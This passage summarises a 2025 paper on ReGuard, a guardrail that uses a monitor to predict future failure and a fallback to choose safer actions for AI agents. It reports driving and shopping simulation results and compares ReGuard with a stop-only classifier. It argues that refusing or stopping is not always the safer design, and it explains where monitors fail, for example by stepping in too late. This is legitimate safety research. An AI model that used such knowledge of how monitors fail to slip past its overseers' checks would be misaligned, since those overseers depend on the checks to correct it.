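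*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents need such a fallback because refusing can itself be dangerous. If an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle, refusing to steer causes a crash. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, has a monitor that predicts whether an action will lead to failure later, and a fallback that chooses a safer action if the monitor predicts failure. The paper defines failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision or an overspent budget. A situation counts as safe if the agent can still avoid failure from then on.

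Pandya and colleagues trained one small Llama model to do both jobs, using reinforcement learning in a simulator. In a driving task described entirely in text, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A controller with direct access to the car's position succeeded in 85.2%, and GPT-5 succeeded in 39.5% with minimal reasoning and no training for the task. They also trained fallbacks on one-step judgements of each action. The fallback succeeded in 81.9% of runs when that controller supplied the labels, but in only 44.4% when another language model did. The quality of the safety signal mattered much more here than how many steps ahead the training accounted for.

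For comparison, they trained a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a safety classifier that can only stop the agent. It had the lowest failure rate, because the simulation ended before the car could crash, but no more cars reached the goal than with no guardrail. Adding a fallback hardly helped, because the monitor had learned to recognise actions that cause an immediate crash, and by the time it stepped in, the car often couldn't avoid one. This is the problem of weak brakes again, and it suggests that the developer should train the monitor and the fallback together.

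The other tests are less convincing. In a shopping task, the agent had to keep a basket under $50 and could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, the same as GPT-4o without special training. In another task, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2% when it stepped in only at risky moments, but Pandya and colleagues had put the correct manoeuvre in its prompt, so the test measured how persuasively it worded the advice. ReGuard was also overconfident in the main driving task, where it recognised only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback couldn't recover.

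A recovery guardrail is less convenient than a filter. Pandya and colleagues need a simulator that reliably identifies unsafe outcomes, and they train each guardrail for one fixed definition of failure, so changing that definition requires retraining. For feedback on a business plan, the outcome that matters is whether the user loses their savings a year later. No simulator can show that, so the developer would have to rely on people's opinions of the text instead.
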